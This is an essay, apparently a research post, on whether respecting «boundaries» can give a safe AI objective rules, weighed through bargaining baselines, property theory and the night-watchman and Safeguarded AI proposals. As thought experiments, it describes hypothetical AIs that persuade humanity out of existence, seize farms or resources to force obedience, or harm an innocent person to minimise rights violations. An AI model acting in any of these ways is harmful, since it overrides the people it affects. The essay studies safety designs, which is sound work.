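This explains a loss that davidad's rule about piercing misses. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* asked whether there is a boundary between a cell and its mitochondria, which supply most of its energy and can't live outside it. The commenter suggested that in the limit of perfect cooperation, there is nowhere left to walk away to and the boundary dissolves. People who have come to depend on an AI-run economy are in a similar position. Nobody has pierced their boundaries, but they have little left to fall back on, so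 they have lost most of their bargaining power.

However, the fence has to be somewhere before the bargaining starts. Ruth and Omar could bargain over where to put it, but Nash's formula would then need an earlier disagreement point. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, described such a hierarchy, in which a failed bargain leads to a new one inside tighter and less comfortable boundaries. If Ruth and Omar can't agree about the field, they fall back on their homes, and if they fight over those, they fall back on their own bodies. A deal that uses their homes as the baseline will differ from one that uses their bodies, and the hierarchy doesn't determine which is fair.

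An AI that cared only about avoiding waste could accept any clear fence, wherever it went, but Ruth and Omar couldn't, because they are arguing about who gets the beans. A third commenter saw a connection with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if nothing gets in the way of bargaining, people with clearly defined property rights will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the rights. Ruth and Omar's shares are consistent with this, since they add up to 10 in every row of the table.

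### Strength, custom and the veil

Critch offers a set of research ideas for finding the disagreement point by looking at what already protects each party. He would first check for a physical boundary strong enough that each side can disengage and live on what is inside it, "taking your ball and going home". Failing that, he would look for a social convention that protects the boundary. If there is none, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance. Behind this veil, a device made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose rules without knowing what position they will have under them.

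If physical strength sets the baseline, the baseline depends on who has power. The slave owner in Nozick's example has walls and guards, and the slave can't leave, so the slave's fallback is the morning beating and any deal that spares him counts as a gain. This test is even less useful against a very powerful AI, because human skin and brick walls would hardly slow it down. People would have the weakest fallback when negotiating with such an AI, which is the case that worries AI safety researchers.

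Convention depends on custom, and the customs of a slave society protect the slave owner. Even better customs protect people unequally. A tenant who argues with her landlord about the rent may lose her home if the talks fail. Hale's worker without property likewise has nothing to live on if he refuses an employer's terms.

The veil of ignorance can give a reason to condemn slavery, since few people would choose rules under which they might be slaves. It can therefore justify a boundary that neither strength nor custom protects, but it does so by moral argument. Somebody has to decide whether infants, animals or AI systems take part in the choice, and how much risk the participants will accept. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility, which could mean accepting a small chance of a terrible life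 in return for large enough gains elsewhere.

The veil also helps much more with rights over bodies than with rights over land. Ruth and Omar could each accept a rule that gives land to whoever holds the deed, or one that gives it to whoever has used it for twenty years. If neither knew whether they would have the deed or the sheep, they would have little reason to prefer one rule to the other.

### Minding one's own business

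Lakin proposed "individual sovereignty" to supply the default action that Richens and colleagues left open. His premise is that a society can't rely on people forcing one another to do things they never agreed to. If Alice can't control Bob, all she can do is mind her own business. Any further duty comes from agreements of limited scope that people add to this default. A doctor who withholds treatment has broken such an agreement but a passer-by who does so has not, so Lakin gets the right answer in both cases without weighing anyone's welfare.

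Laws that require people to rescue strangers are a harder test. In France, a passer-by who could safely help someone in danger and doesn't can be imprisoned, while English law imposes no general duty to rescue. Lakin says that everyone "agrees" (his quotation marks) to such a law by living in the society that has it, but this isn't agreement in the ordinary sense. David Friedman, in *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), recalls that the nineteenth-century American anarchist Lysander Spooner answered such arguments by saying that people who didn't sign a contract aren't bound by it.

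If living somewhere counts as agreeing to its laws, then people have also agreed to taxes, conscription and every rule about who owns which field. By that standard, even a slave has agreed to the laws that permit slavery. If it doesn't count, rescue laws force people to do something they haven't agreed to, which Lakin's premise rules out. He could consistently give up the rescue laws and let the passer-by walk on, but he would be left with an inaction baseline with contracts added to it, and the contracts would again raise the question of who owns the well.

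Lakin's premise also depends on what people can do to each other. He says that nobody can control another person's actions or observe their experience, but he concedes in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that this could change. He writes that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would not be sovereign from your perspective, and "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". A sufficiently advanced AI might be able to do this to everyone.

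Davidad suggests a possible answer in the same exchange. An AI could use boundaries to identify the humans in the world, then define a cooperative game with them as players. It would treat them as players even if it could predict them so well that it would more naturally see them as background characters in a video game. Davidad says he hasn't thought much about this, but it seems a better foundation than Lakin's. People would be sovereign because the designers had decided to treat them that way, and this would remain true however clever the AI became.

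### Lines that both sides can see

Friedman wants to explain property without relying on morality or law. He starts with a game in which two people see the same eleven numbers and win a prize if they choose the same one without talking. Two mathematicians will probably both choose 2, the only even prime, while most other people will choose 100. Economists call such a choice a focal point, or a Schelling point after Thomas Schelling, who came up with the idea. People settle on it because it stands out and each expects the other to notice.

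Two farmers living without police or courts would both gain by agreeing on who owns what instead of fighting, but each has a reason to overstate the least he will accept. If a stream runs between the farms, they will probably settle on it as the boundary. Each can believably refuse to pay the other even a small tribute, because once he gives up the stream, there is no other obvious place to stop conceding.

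An agreement then becomes a focal point itself. Suppose you promise me a bushel of apples if I cut down a tree that shades your orchard. I cut it down, but you don't give me the apples. I am no stronger than before, but my threat to damage the orchard is more believable because I am now defending a line we both recognise. Friedman thinks this also explains why Britain fought for the Falkland Islands in 1982 at a cost far beyond what they were worth. In Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), he describes civil order as "a set of imaginary lines" that mark what each of us feels entitled to and will accept heavy losses to defend.

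Critch has a similar idea. He conjectures that living systems converge on respect for boundaries, and in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he describes such respect as a possible focal point. If he is right, people and an AI that shared almost no values could still agree to leave each other's boundaries alone.

But the stream became a boundary between Friedman's farmers because each expected the other to stop there. The stream was there before them, and so was a ridge that they might have chosen instead. In cases like this, boundaries result from coordination, so people can't use them to start coordinating. Critch's order of events is more plausible for bodies, since skin separates a person from her surroundings whether or not anyone respects it. Even then, other people have to agree to leave her body alone, and for most of history many of them didn't.

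Critch admires the Belmont Report, which sets out how researchers in the United States should treat human subjects, as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution (science) should respect people's autonomy. A government commission wrote it in the 1970s, after the public learned that federal health officials in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study them. So scientists didn't arrive at its standards simply by recognising where people's boundaries were. Much of the wrong done at Tuskegee was withholding penicillin, which davidad's rule wouldn't count as piercing a boundary.

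Friedman's theory also gives reasons to doubt that focal points would work with a superhuman AI. Focal points exist only because people consider a few of the many ways to classify things, and Friedman points out that to a mind of sufficient scope every number is unique. An AI could learn that people find 2 or the stream special, but it could also change what they find special. Friedman notes that talking about prime numbers before the game might change what the players choose, and that much ordinary bargaining consists of getting the other side to see the situation in a way that suits you. His farmers are also about equally strong, whereas an AI that could take both farms without losing anything would have no reason to stop at the stream.

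A focal point also doesn't have to be fair, and Friedman never says that it does. He observes that billions of people respect property claims that seem "either morally arbitrary or clearly unjust". Slave owners, for example, knew who owned which slaves. The disputed field also has no single focal point, because Ruth's deed and Omar's twenty years of grazing both stand out.

### Two starting points for a bargain

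If custom doesn't provide a fair starting point, perhaps a theory of rational agreement can. The American economist James Buchanan tried to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people without assuming that they begin as equals. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), two people share an island that has no law. Each adjusts how much effort they put into gathering food, guarding it and stealing from the other, until neither can gain by changing the mix. Buchanan calls what they end up with the "natural distribution", and he recognises no other starting point for a contract. They first agree to disarm a little, which saves them both effort. According to Econlib's summary, the theory requires unanimous agreement but no appeal to natural law.

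The philosopher David Gauthier defended a different starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He would first take away whatever each party gained by making the other worse off. A person counts as worse off if they have less than they would have had in the other party's absence.

Suppose Ruth and Omar are on the island and could gather 10 baskets of food a season by working together. Alone, she would gather 4 and he would gather 3. But Omar fights better, so without a contract he ends up with 5 and she with 1.

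| Starting point | Ruth's fallback | Omar's fallback | Ruth gets | Omar gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: after the raiding | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Gauthier: as if each were alone | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

These shares come from Nash's formula, and Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains gives the same result here. On Buchanan's account, Ruth signs a contract that leaves her with less than she could have gathered alone. Buchanan himself says that if one party is strong enough, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. He also denies that letting people keep what they produce has any special status, although they may well settle on it when it leaves both better off than fighting. Omar would refuse that arrangement, since he gets 5 baskets by stealing and 3 by honest work.

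Gauthier answered with a parable. Some masters spend a great deal on guards and whips, so they offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them. Both sides gain from the deal and agree to it. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving and go home. Gauthier concludes that a bargain based on coercion lasts only as long as the coercion does.

Buchanan could reply that the masters would pick up their whips again. That may be true, but the bargain then depends on a threat that the contract was supposed to end. An AI night watchman would make things worse for the former slaves, because if it enforced the contract they had signed, they could never walk away and the masters would no longer need to threaten them. A bad starting point therefore matters more when a machine enforces the bargain than when people can later refuse to keep it.

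Gauthier's baseline works well in some cases that otherwise seem to require a property deed. If Omar's well is a natural spring, Ruth would have had the water without him, so he makes her worse off by locking the gate. If he dug the well, she would have had no water without him, so locking the gate doesn't make her worse off. An AI could tell these cases apart by finding out whether he dug the well. But each of them would have had the whole field without the other, and no bargain can give both of them that much. Gauthier therefore needs a further rule about who may fence off land, and such a rule is part of an entitlement theory.

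DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* tries to avoid choosing between starting points. It studies ways of changing how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For instance, Ruth and Omar might agree that if they are ever about to fight, a neighbour will judge who would win, and they will accept the result instead of fighting. This spares them injuries without requiring them to agree on what is fair. But it leaves their bargaining power unchanged, so Ruth still loses because Omar is the better fighter. That limitation is acceptable for DiGiovanni's main aim, which is to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, but it means an AI couldn't use this approach to work out whose field it is.

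### Borrowing the law's boundaries

Miyazono's more practical suggestion is that an AI could enforce the boundaries the law already protects. He thinks such systems would be easier to introduce than ones that enforced only the boundaries somebody could derive objectively.

Existing law already answers many questions about what people have rights to and which baseline to use when they are wronged. Many legal systems let people acquire rights over land by using it openly for long enough, so an AI could look up whether twenty years of grazing is sufficient. Courts can resolve cases where the statutes are unclear. In English and American law, someone who sues over a broken contract can usually claim enough money to put her where she would have been had the other side performed it, while someone who sues over an injury can claim enough to put her where she would have been without the injury. Judges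 have had centuries to work out which baseline suits which kind of case, and AI designers would be foolish to start again instead of building on that work.

An AI that used the law in this way would need far less than a full account of human values. But it would be using an entitlement theory that legislators and judges wrote. Its designers would also have to choose between the law as written and the law as the police enforce it. Friedman notes that one could say people in Holland have a right to buy marijuana, and Americans a right to drive five miles an hour over the speed limit, because the police won't arrest them, even though both are illegal. An AI that enforced the written law would take away liberties that people have in practice. If it followed police practice, it would copy whatever prejudices the police have.

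The date of the law matters too. An AI that enforced American law as it stood in 1850 would have helped to return escaped slaves to their owners, as the Fugitive Slave Act required. If designers let the AI's boundaries change with the law, anyone who gains control of the legislature can redraw them, including the boundary around the body. It seems sensible to make an exception for bodies and let the law settle the rest, but designers would need a basis other than the law for that exception.

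Friedman has a deeper objection to treating law as the foundation of rights. If my field is mine because the police will arrest anyone who takes it, something must make the police do that. Another law can't fully explain it, because somebody has to enforce that law too. This hardly matters for an AI that only consults the law, since it can rely on a working legal system as everyone else does. It would matter if AI systems replaced the police, because the law would then depend on AI systems that get their instructions from the law.

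### The world without the AI

Davidad has proposed the world as it would be without a powerful AI as a baseline, which doesn't depend on law or a theory of property. He uses this baseline in two ways in *A list of core AI safety problems*.

One use resembles an impact measure. A plan's score should fall the further it makes the world diverge from the status quo, in which "no powerful AI systems take any actions". Davidad saw that an AI might then take control of irrelevant things to make them go as predicted, like the agent that kept the sushi from the customer. His remedy is to give the AI uncertainty about human behaviour too deep for a single probability to express. Since the AI can't tell what people would have done, the best way to limit the worst possible divergence is to leave them alone. This addresses interference, but a reader asked how he would define divergence, given that any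 useful act has distant side effects. Impact measures have the same problem with side effects on the weather.

Davidad also uses the baseline to determine what an AI may do for people. He thinks its plans should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. To choose among plans, he would use Nash bargaining with a "random dictator" as the disagreement point, meaning that if people can't agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide.

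Thomas Cederborg, the critic who worried about an AI that wants to hurt Steve, objected that this would give enormous power to fanatics. Suppose one person in a million, if the lottery picked them, would have an AI torture everyone they consider a heretic, including Steve. If Steve thinks the worst an AI could do to him is ten million times as bad as his ordinary life is good, that chance lowers the expected value of his fallback by ten times the value of his ordinary life, so he would accept almost any deal to avoid the lottery.

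Davidad replied that Cederborg had misread the proposal. The winner of the lottery may choose only among Pareto improvements over a baseline of "no superintelligence". Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than they would have been without the AI, so the winner could not choose it.

This answers the objection about torture, but Cederborg then argued that the list is empty. Suppose Gregg and Jeff each consider the other a heretic, and each believes that an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. If the AI punishes Jeff, Jeff is worse off than he would have been without it, and if it doesn't, Gregg is worse off by his own standards. The AI can do nothing that both prefer to its never having existed, and two such people in a population of billions are enough to make the list empty.

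Cederborg makes the same objection to Critch's veil of ignorance. Gregg's desire to see heretics punished doesn't depend on his own position in society, so hiding that position from him won't change his mind. There is no fallback that both he and the people he wants punished would accept.

One reply is that even fanatics trade with people they despise. For example, nine heretics and one fanatic might have 20 new cakes to share. Everyone values their own cakes equally, but each cake a heretic gets harms the fanatic as much as one of his own benefits him. If each heretic gets 1 cake and the fanatic gets 11, everyone is better off, since the fanatic gains 11 and loses 9. So Pareto improvements can exist despite his hatred. But without the hatred, an equal division would have given him only 2 cakes. A rule that lets anyone veto any loss therefore rewards people for resenting their neighbours,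 and it still fails if even one person can't be compensated.

Cederborg's argument is convincing against a rule that requires everyone's approval, but Davidad asks only that plans come "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, and he judges them by people's well-being as well as by their own standards. He could therefore ignore Gregg's distress that Jeff is unharmed, as almost everyone would want, though overruling Gregg again assumes an entitlement.

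Leaving out preferences like Gregg's doesn't make the baseline neutral either. In a society with slavery, the world without the AI contains slaves, and freeing them makes their owners poorer. To count as a Pareto improvement, emancipation would have to include payment to the owners. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

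## Can a minimal safety target do without an exact baseline?

davidad's conjecture is only about avoiding extinction and comparable disasters, so he didn't need boundaries to settle all disputes about who gets what, such as those over beans, wells and compensation for slave owners. According to *Safety first*, a 2024 post on the same idea, safety requires only that "actively harmful outcomes do not occur". If an AI kills everyone, people are worse off whether the baseline is how they were before, what is typical, or what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Designers may therefore be able to leave the baseline vague, much as a country can ban murder while its courts still argue about property lines.

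D'Alessandro reasons similarly. He counts an AI as safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and he leaves open what makes a harm undue. He can do so because he discusses only extinction and other extreme harms, and an AI with more than a trivial chance of causing those is unsafe "on anyone's view".

### What every baseline condemns

One can turn this defence into a rule. Let *B* be the set of plausible baselines, and let *h*(*a*, *b*) be how much worse off people are after act *a* than in baseline *b*. If *c* is the level of harm that counts as a catastrophe, the AI must not do *a* when

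*h*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *c* for every *b* in *B*

Designers don't have to know which baseline is right, as long as *B* includes it. The table applies the rule to seven acts and omissions.

| What the AI does | Compared with how things were | Compared with what is typical | Compared with the AI doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots everyone | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Releases a deadly new virus | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
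| Lets a natural pandemic spread | Catastrophe | Unclear, since epidemics recur | No difference |
| Strips the oxygen from the air | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Burns the world's crops | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Stops running the farms it took over | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No difference |
| Talks nearly everyone out of having children | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

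The rule forbids shooting everyone, releasing the virus, stripping the oxygen and burning the crops. That covers much of what people fear from a hostile AI, and Ruth and Omar's continuing disagreement is no reason to dismiss it. The rule also forbids enslaving everyone, provided that designers leave out of *B* the baseline of what is typical, which would permit enslavement in a society where most people are already slaves. Leaving that baseline out takes a moral judgement, but hardly anyone now disputes it.

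Food and air cause a different problem. Burning someone's crops is wrong under all three baselines, yet davidad says that destroying someone's food sources almost surely doesn't pierce their boundary. A commenter on Lakin's post *Protecting agent boundaries* added that an AI could wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun, and Lakin replied that this might be a violation. On davidad's definition, the answer depends on the abstract model of a person, and a more accurate model of the body would protect people less. If the model assumes ordinary air, it will poorly predict what happens to people who are suffocating, so the AI has pierced their boundaries. If the model includes people's need for oxygen, it will correctly predict that they die without it, so there is no excess error and the AI hasn't pierced their boundaries.

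Persuasion is harder still. Suppose an AI convinces nearly everyone, without lying, that having children is wrong. Humanity dies out, but the people it persuaded live long lives and may be content with their decision. The outcome differs from every baseline, but that doesn't settle whether anyone was harmed. D'Alessandro thinks such an extinction would be a tragedy, because it would result from a campaign by a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly convincing agent. He compares it to suicide under social pressure. But he also finds it hard to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion by someone who is very skilled and knows the audience well.

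Designers could instead forbid whatever *any* plausible baseline condemns. This would stop the persuasion campaign if one of those baselines condemned it, but it could leave an AI with no permitted choice. For example, if the AI that runs the economy stops, people lose what they had yesterday, but if it continues, they may become far less able to look after themselves than if nobody had built it.

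An AI will also mostly face risks of disaster rather than certainties. D'Alessandro points out that nearly every act has some probability of causing serious harm, so an AI that had to avoid any such probability couldn't act at all. Designers could instead set a threshold for that probability, but a threshold alone doesn't rank the acts that exceed it, and an AI forced to choose between a thousand deaths and extinction should choose the thousand deaths.

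A threshold needs a baseline too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century. An AI could run a vaccine laboratory that would halve that risk but would have a 1% chance of causing such a pandemic itself, so the total risk would fall to 6%. A rule that caps the total risk at 3% forbids both running the laboratory and doing nothing. A rule that applies the same cap only to pandemics that wouldn't have happened without the AI allows the laboratory, because that risk is 1%. Even people who agree that a pandemic would be a catastrophe need a baseline to decide whether the AI may try to prevent one.

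### Water, food and air

Davidad addresses starvation by adding "a handful of constructive goals" to the prohibitions. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he lists clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. His exchange with Lakin, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, allows a few more, as long as the list stays short enough to manage.

The list looks like a technical supplement, since people who disagree about justice mostly agree about what a body needs. It also has an advantage over davidad's definition of piercing because it can set fixed levels. Ordinary air is about 20.9% oxygen, and American workplace rules treat anything below 19.5% as deficient. If AI-run factories lowered the level by a tenth of a percentage point each year, a comparison with the previous year would show only a tiny change, but the air would reach the limit after fourteen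 years. An AI with a fixed limit would notice this without asking what was typical or what would have happened otherwise.

The fixed levels replace the baseline with an entitlement. A rule that everyone must have enough to eat gives each person a claim to food, whoever owns the farms. Nozick rejected general rights of this kind because providing the food takes materials and labour that other people may already have rights to. Someone who starts from the non-aggression principle therefore can't treat davidad's list as a minor technical addition.

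D'Alessandro imagines an AI that acquires a large share of the resources civilisation depends on and refuses to sell them at prices people can afford. It may do this without ever touching anyone. If people have a claim to food, "obey me and I will feed you" is a threat, like the slave owner's proposal; otherwise it is an offer.

How much theory the list contains depends on how high designers set the levels. Setting a survival ration requires little beyond physiology and the premise that nobody should starve, but an AI could provide it while keeping humanity in comfortable captivity. Davidad's formula for the night watchman includes something more ambitious, "baseline access to natural resources". That could mean whatever each person has now, which would preserve the present distribution, or an equal share of the planet, which would give everyone a little under two hectares of land, ice and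 desert included. Economists and philosophers have argued about that choice for centuries, and physiology can't settle it.

### Stopping other people

An AI that only limits its own acts can usually leave such arguments to others. If Omar leads Ruth out of the field by the arm, the AI hasn't touched her. Davidad wanted more, at least for a world with many powerful AIs. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023; MVP stands for "minimum viable product") quotes him as saying that a night watchman able to threaten force is necessary. He added that perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

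A night watchman could try to do this without working out who the aggressor is, by simply separating the people involved. But it would then have to stop Omar even if the field is his, and stop a police officer from arresting a burglar. Between states, a watchman switched on during a war would freeze the front line, so a government that expected this would have a reason to advance as far as possible first. To avoid these results, the watchman needs to know who is entitled to be where.

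Neyman proposes a narrower job in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. His watchman would leave individual murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, it would warn the Russian government and, if the warning failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. This respects the soldiers' bodies but not their government's property, which seems right. A commenter pointed out that if war is no longer the last resort in negotiations, something else has to take its place. The commenter suggested keeping present property rights on Earth, without war, but saw no similar answer for space, which nobody owns yet.

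Neyman wants the watchman to stop premature claims to space. He compares them with an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada for the rest of the Milky Way. The watchman would also prevent extortion, such as an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Neither rule follows from a ban on violence, because the first requires a view about how people can come to own a star and the second a view about which pressures are legitimate in a negotiation.

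Knowing who the aggressor is doesn't settle what the watchman may do to bystanders. Nozick contrasted side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimise total rights violations. In his example, a mob will rampage through part of a town, killing and burning, unless someone punishes a man known to be innocent. Minimising violations favours punishing him, but a side constraint forbids it even if the mob then attacks.

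Davidad's formula, which he gave in a tweet and not as a finished design, is a goal, though it resembles a side constraint because it doesn't add up people's scores. Suppose the mob will kill five people, and each citizen scores −10 if killed, −4 if jailed and 0 if left alone.

| The watchman's rule | The mob demands the man's death | The mob will settle for jailing him |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total violations | Kill him (−10 instead of −50) | Jail him (−4 instead of −50) |
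| Raise the lowest score | Indifferent (−10 either way) | Jail him (−4 instead of −10) |
| Side constraint | Refuse | Refuse |

The indifference in the middle row reflects a flaw: once one citizen is dead, the lowest score can't improve, so the watchman has no reason to protect anyone else. The usual fix is to compare the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. But then the watchman kills the innocent man, because one death with five people left alone ranks above five deaths. Davidad could prevent this by adding a side constraint on the watchman's own acts, but the watchman would then sometimes have to let a mob kill people.

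Lakin also dislikes the idea of an AI that minimises violations, and in *Protecting agent boundaries* suggests looking at how a violation comes about. A sword can pierce a cat only if the sword exists, the two meet, and the cat fails to defend itself. We can therefore prevent violations by removing threats, keeping them away from their victims or strengthening the victims' defences. Lakin's examples of stronger defences include vaccines, encryption and AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages.

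Strengthening defences is the most promising way to defend boundaries without judging disputes. A vaccine works whether the virus came from a terrorist or a bat, so nobody has to identify an aggressor before giving it. Removing threats requires deciding what counts as a threat, and when a commenter asked about this, Lakin said he wasn't sure how to define it. The commenter also worried that people use defences to attack, as they have with nearly all weapons. Lakin shared the worry but noted that encryption is an exception. Stronger defences for property would also bring back the dispute over who owns what, because a better padlock on the gate defends Omar's boundary if the well is his but violates Ruth's if it is hers.

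### Would an AI that followed such rules be safe?

D'Alessandro's warning about duty-based AI rests partly on a view found in many duty-based theories, that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Having a child creates a life with both pains and pleasures. If causing the pains is a harm, and the pleasures don't outweigh them by a very large margin, then having children is wrong. Few people accept this conclusion, but an AI that held the premises and lacked human common sense might act on it.

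Such an AI wouldn't necessarily interfere with parents. On the usual view, a duty not to harm governs one's own acts and doesn't require one to stop others from doing harm. But the AI might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies, in which case it would help create perhaps 10²³ new people. Some philosophers think one may violate a few rights now to avoid violating many more later. D'Alessandro warns that, by this reasoning, painlessly killing the 10¹⁰ people alive today could look like an easy choice. An AI that ruled out killing might still consider mass sterilisation or persuasion.

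Boundary rules have an extreme version of the same asymmetry, since crossing a boundary counts against an act but no benefit counts in its favour. But the argument probably doesn't apply to an AI that only respects boundaries, because conceiving a child doesn't cross any of the child's boundaries. D'Alessandro makes a similar point about libertarian theories, which forbid using people without their consent. It is less obvious that creating someone must involve using them.

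The problem is harder to avoid for Davidad's night watchman. Its score is that of the lowest-scoring citizen and can never rise above zero, so a new citizen can lower it but can't raise it. An AI that maximised this score would have a reason to reduce births, and it could try to do so by persuasion, without piercing anyone's boundary. Davidad has elsewhere spoken of defending *existing* sentient beings. Counting only them would remove the incentive, but the watchman would then have no reason to protect anyone born after it was switched on. He has also proposed keeping very capable systems in a box and using them only for bounded tasks over limited periods, which would give an AI much less opportunity to reshape the population.

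In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, the commenter who imagined an AI abandoning the economy it runs makes the broader claim that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure existential safety. The commenter accepts that researchers could formalise boundaries, but sees ethics as a style of behaviour that people can describe with endlessly many theories, none of them complete. On this view, no single rule could resolve every conflict between nested or overlapping systems.

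The commenter's examples support less than this. Surgery and killing Hitler in 1940 are cases where crossing a boundary seems right, so they show that a ban on crossings is a poor guide to ethics. Davidad needs only a ban that prevents catastrophe, and an AI that refused to operate on anyone would not end humanity. The abandoned economy is a better example because everybody dies. A duty to keep people fed would close that gap, but a critic could then look for another, such as the persuasion campaign. Each gap refutes one list without proving that every list has a gap. But an AI might find gaps that people would miss, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to rely on the list.

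### Power that nobody can check

When D'Alessandro advised boundary researchers to read Nozick's successors, he also said they would have to grapple with the difference between non-interference and non-domination. A person is dominated if someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if the power is never used. The idea belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control over AI, quotes Philip Pettit, the idea's best-known modern defender. Pettit distinguishes people who escape interference because the powerful happen to like them from people who are "more or less invulnerable to it".

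The traditional example of domination is a slave with a kind owner. Nobody beats the slave, so there is no boundary crossing to measure, but the owner could change his mind tomorrow. The AI that runs the economy has the same kind of power over people long before it stops any machines. It would therefore already be breaking a rule against domination while the farms were still working, and it wouldn't matter whether stopping them later counted as killing people or as letting them die.

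Such a rule avoids one form of the baseline problem because it considers what the powerful could do, not whether anyone is worse off than before. It still requires a standard for when power is arbitrary. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to unaccountable power, and that protecting freedom means giving people ways to hold the powerful to account. The standard then depends partly on institutions, such as courts, elections and rights of appeal, which one can often inspect without knowing who owns a field. But if Omar may lock the gate to the well whenever he likes, whether he dominates Ruth depends on whether she has other water and, for anyone who takes property seriously, on whether he owns the well.

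Non-domination also conflicts with the night watchman, because a watchman that nobody could overrule would dominate everyone, however well it behaved. Davidad acknowledges that a single failure of the watchman's robustness would be fatal. Neyman would let a consensus of the major powers amend or retire his watchman, which limits its power but leaves citizens of small countries dependent on large ones. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's constraints coerce people, the main coercer is whoever wrote the constraints. Giving every person a veto would prevent one group from controlling the watchman, but would also let any would-be invader switch it off.

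Humans' power to switch off an AI also raises the question of whether they dominate it. *The Veto Variable* notes that a human who can veto an AI's acts at any time and for any reason has arbitrary discretion over it. If the AI could suffer domination, the same principle would condemn this arrangement. The paper sets that question aside, but anyone defending a boundary proposal that treats some AIs as citizens, as davidad's night watchman might, would have to answer it.

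### What Safeguarded AI specifies now

Davidad (Dalrymple) has moved towards smaller problems in his own research. His thesis for ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system against a mathematical model of its surroundings before anyone used it. One example of a specification caps the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This is an inaction baseline, the same rule that allowed the vaccine laboratory.

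In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that the programme had cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme would put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

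Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to these tools and starts with cybersecurity. It doesn't mention agent boundaries, membranes or Markov blankets. A firewall is one of Critch's original examples of a boundary, but its designers don't have to find the boundary by measuring information, because the network's owner tells them what may pass.

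The inaction baseline remains in Ammann's example of a limit on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". As with the car on the winding road, that limit alone would be too lenient for an AI that balances a power grid, because doing nothing could also cause a blackout. Engineers have a better standard in the British rules, which normally require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Like the limit on oxygen, this range is fixed, so an AI can check it without working out what would have happened otherwise.

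A frequency limit doesn't determine whose electricity to cut when there isn't enough for everyone. Ammann treats choices like this as questions for the people they affect. The thesis discusses how groups with different interests can deliberate about acceptable risks, as well as bargaining methods for combining their preferences. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and practical philosophy to work on how specifications can reflect a society's values.
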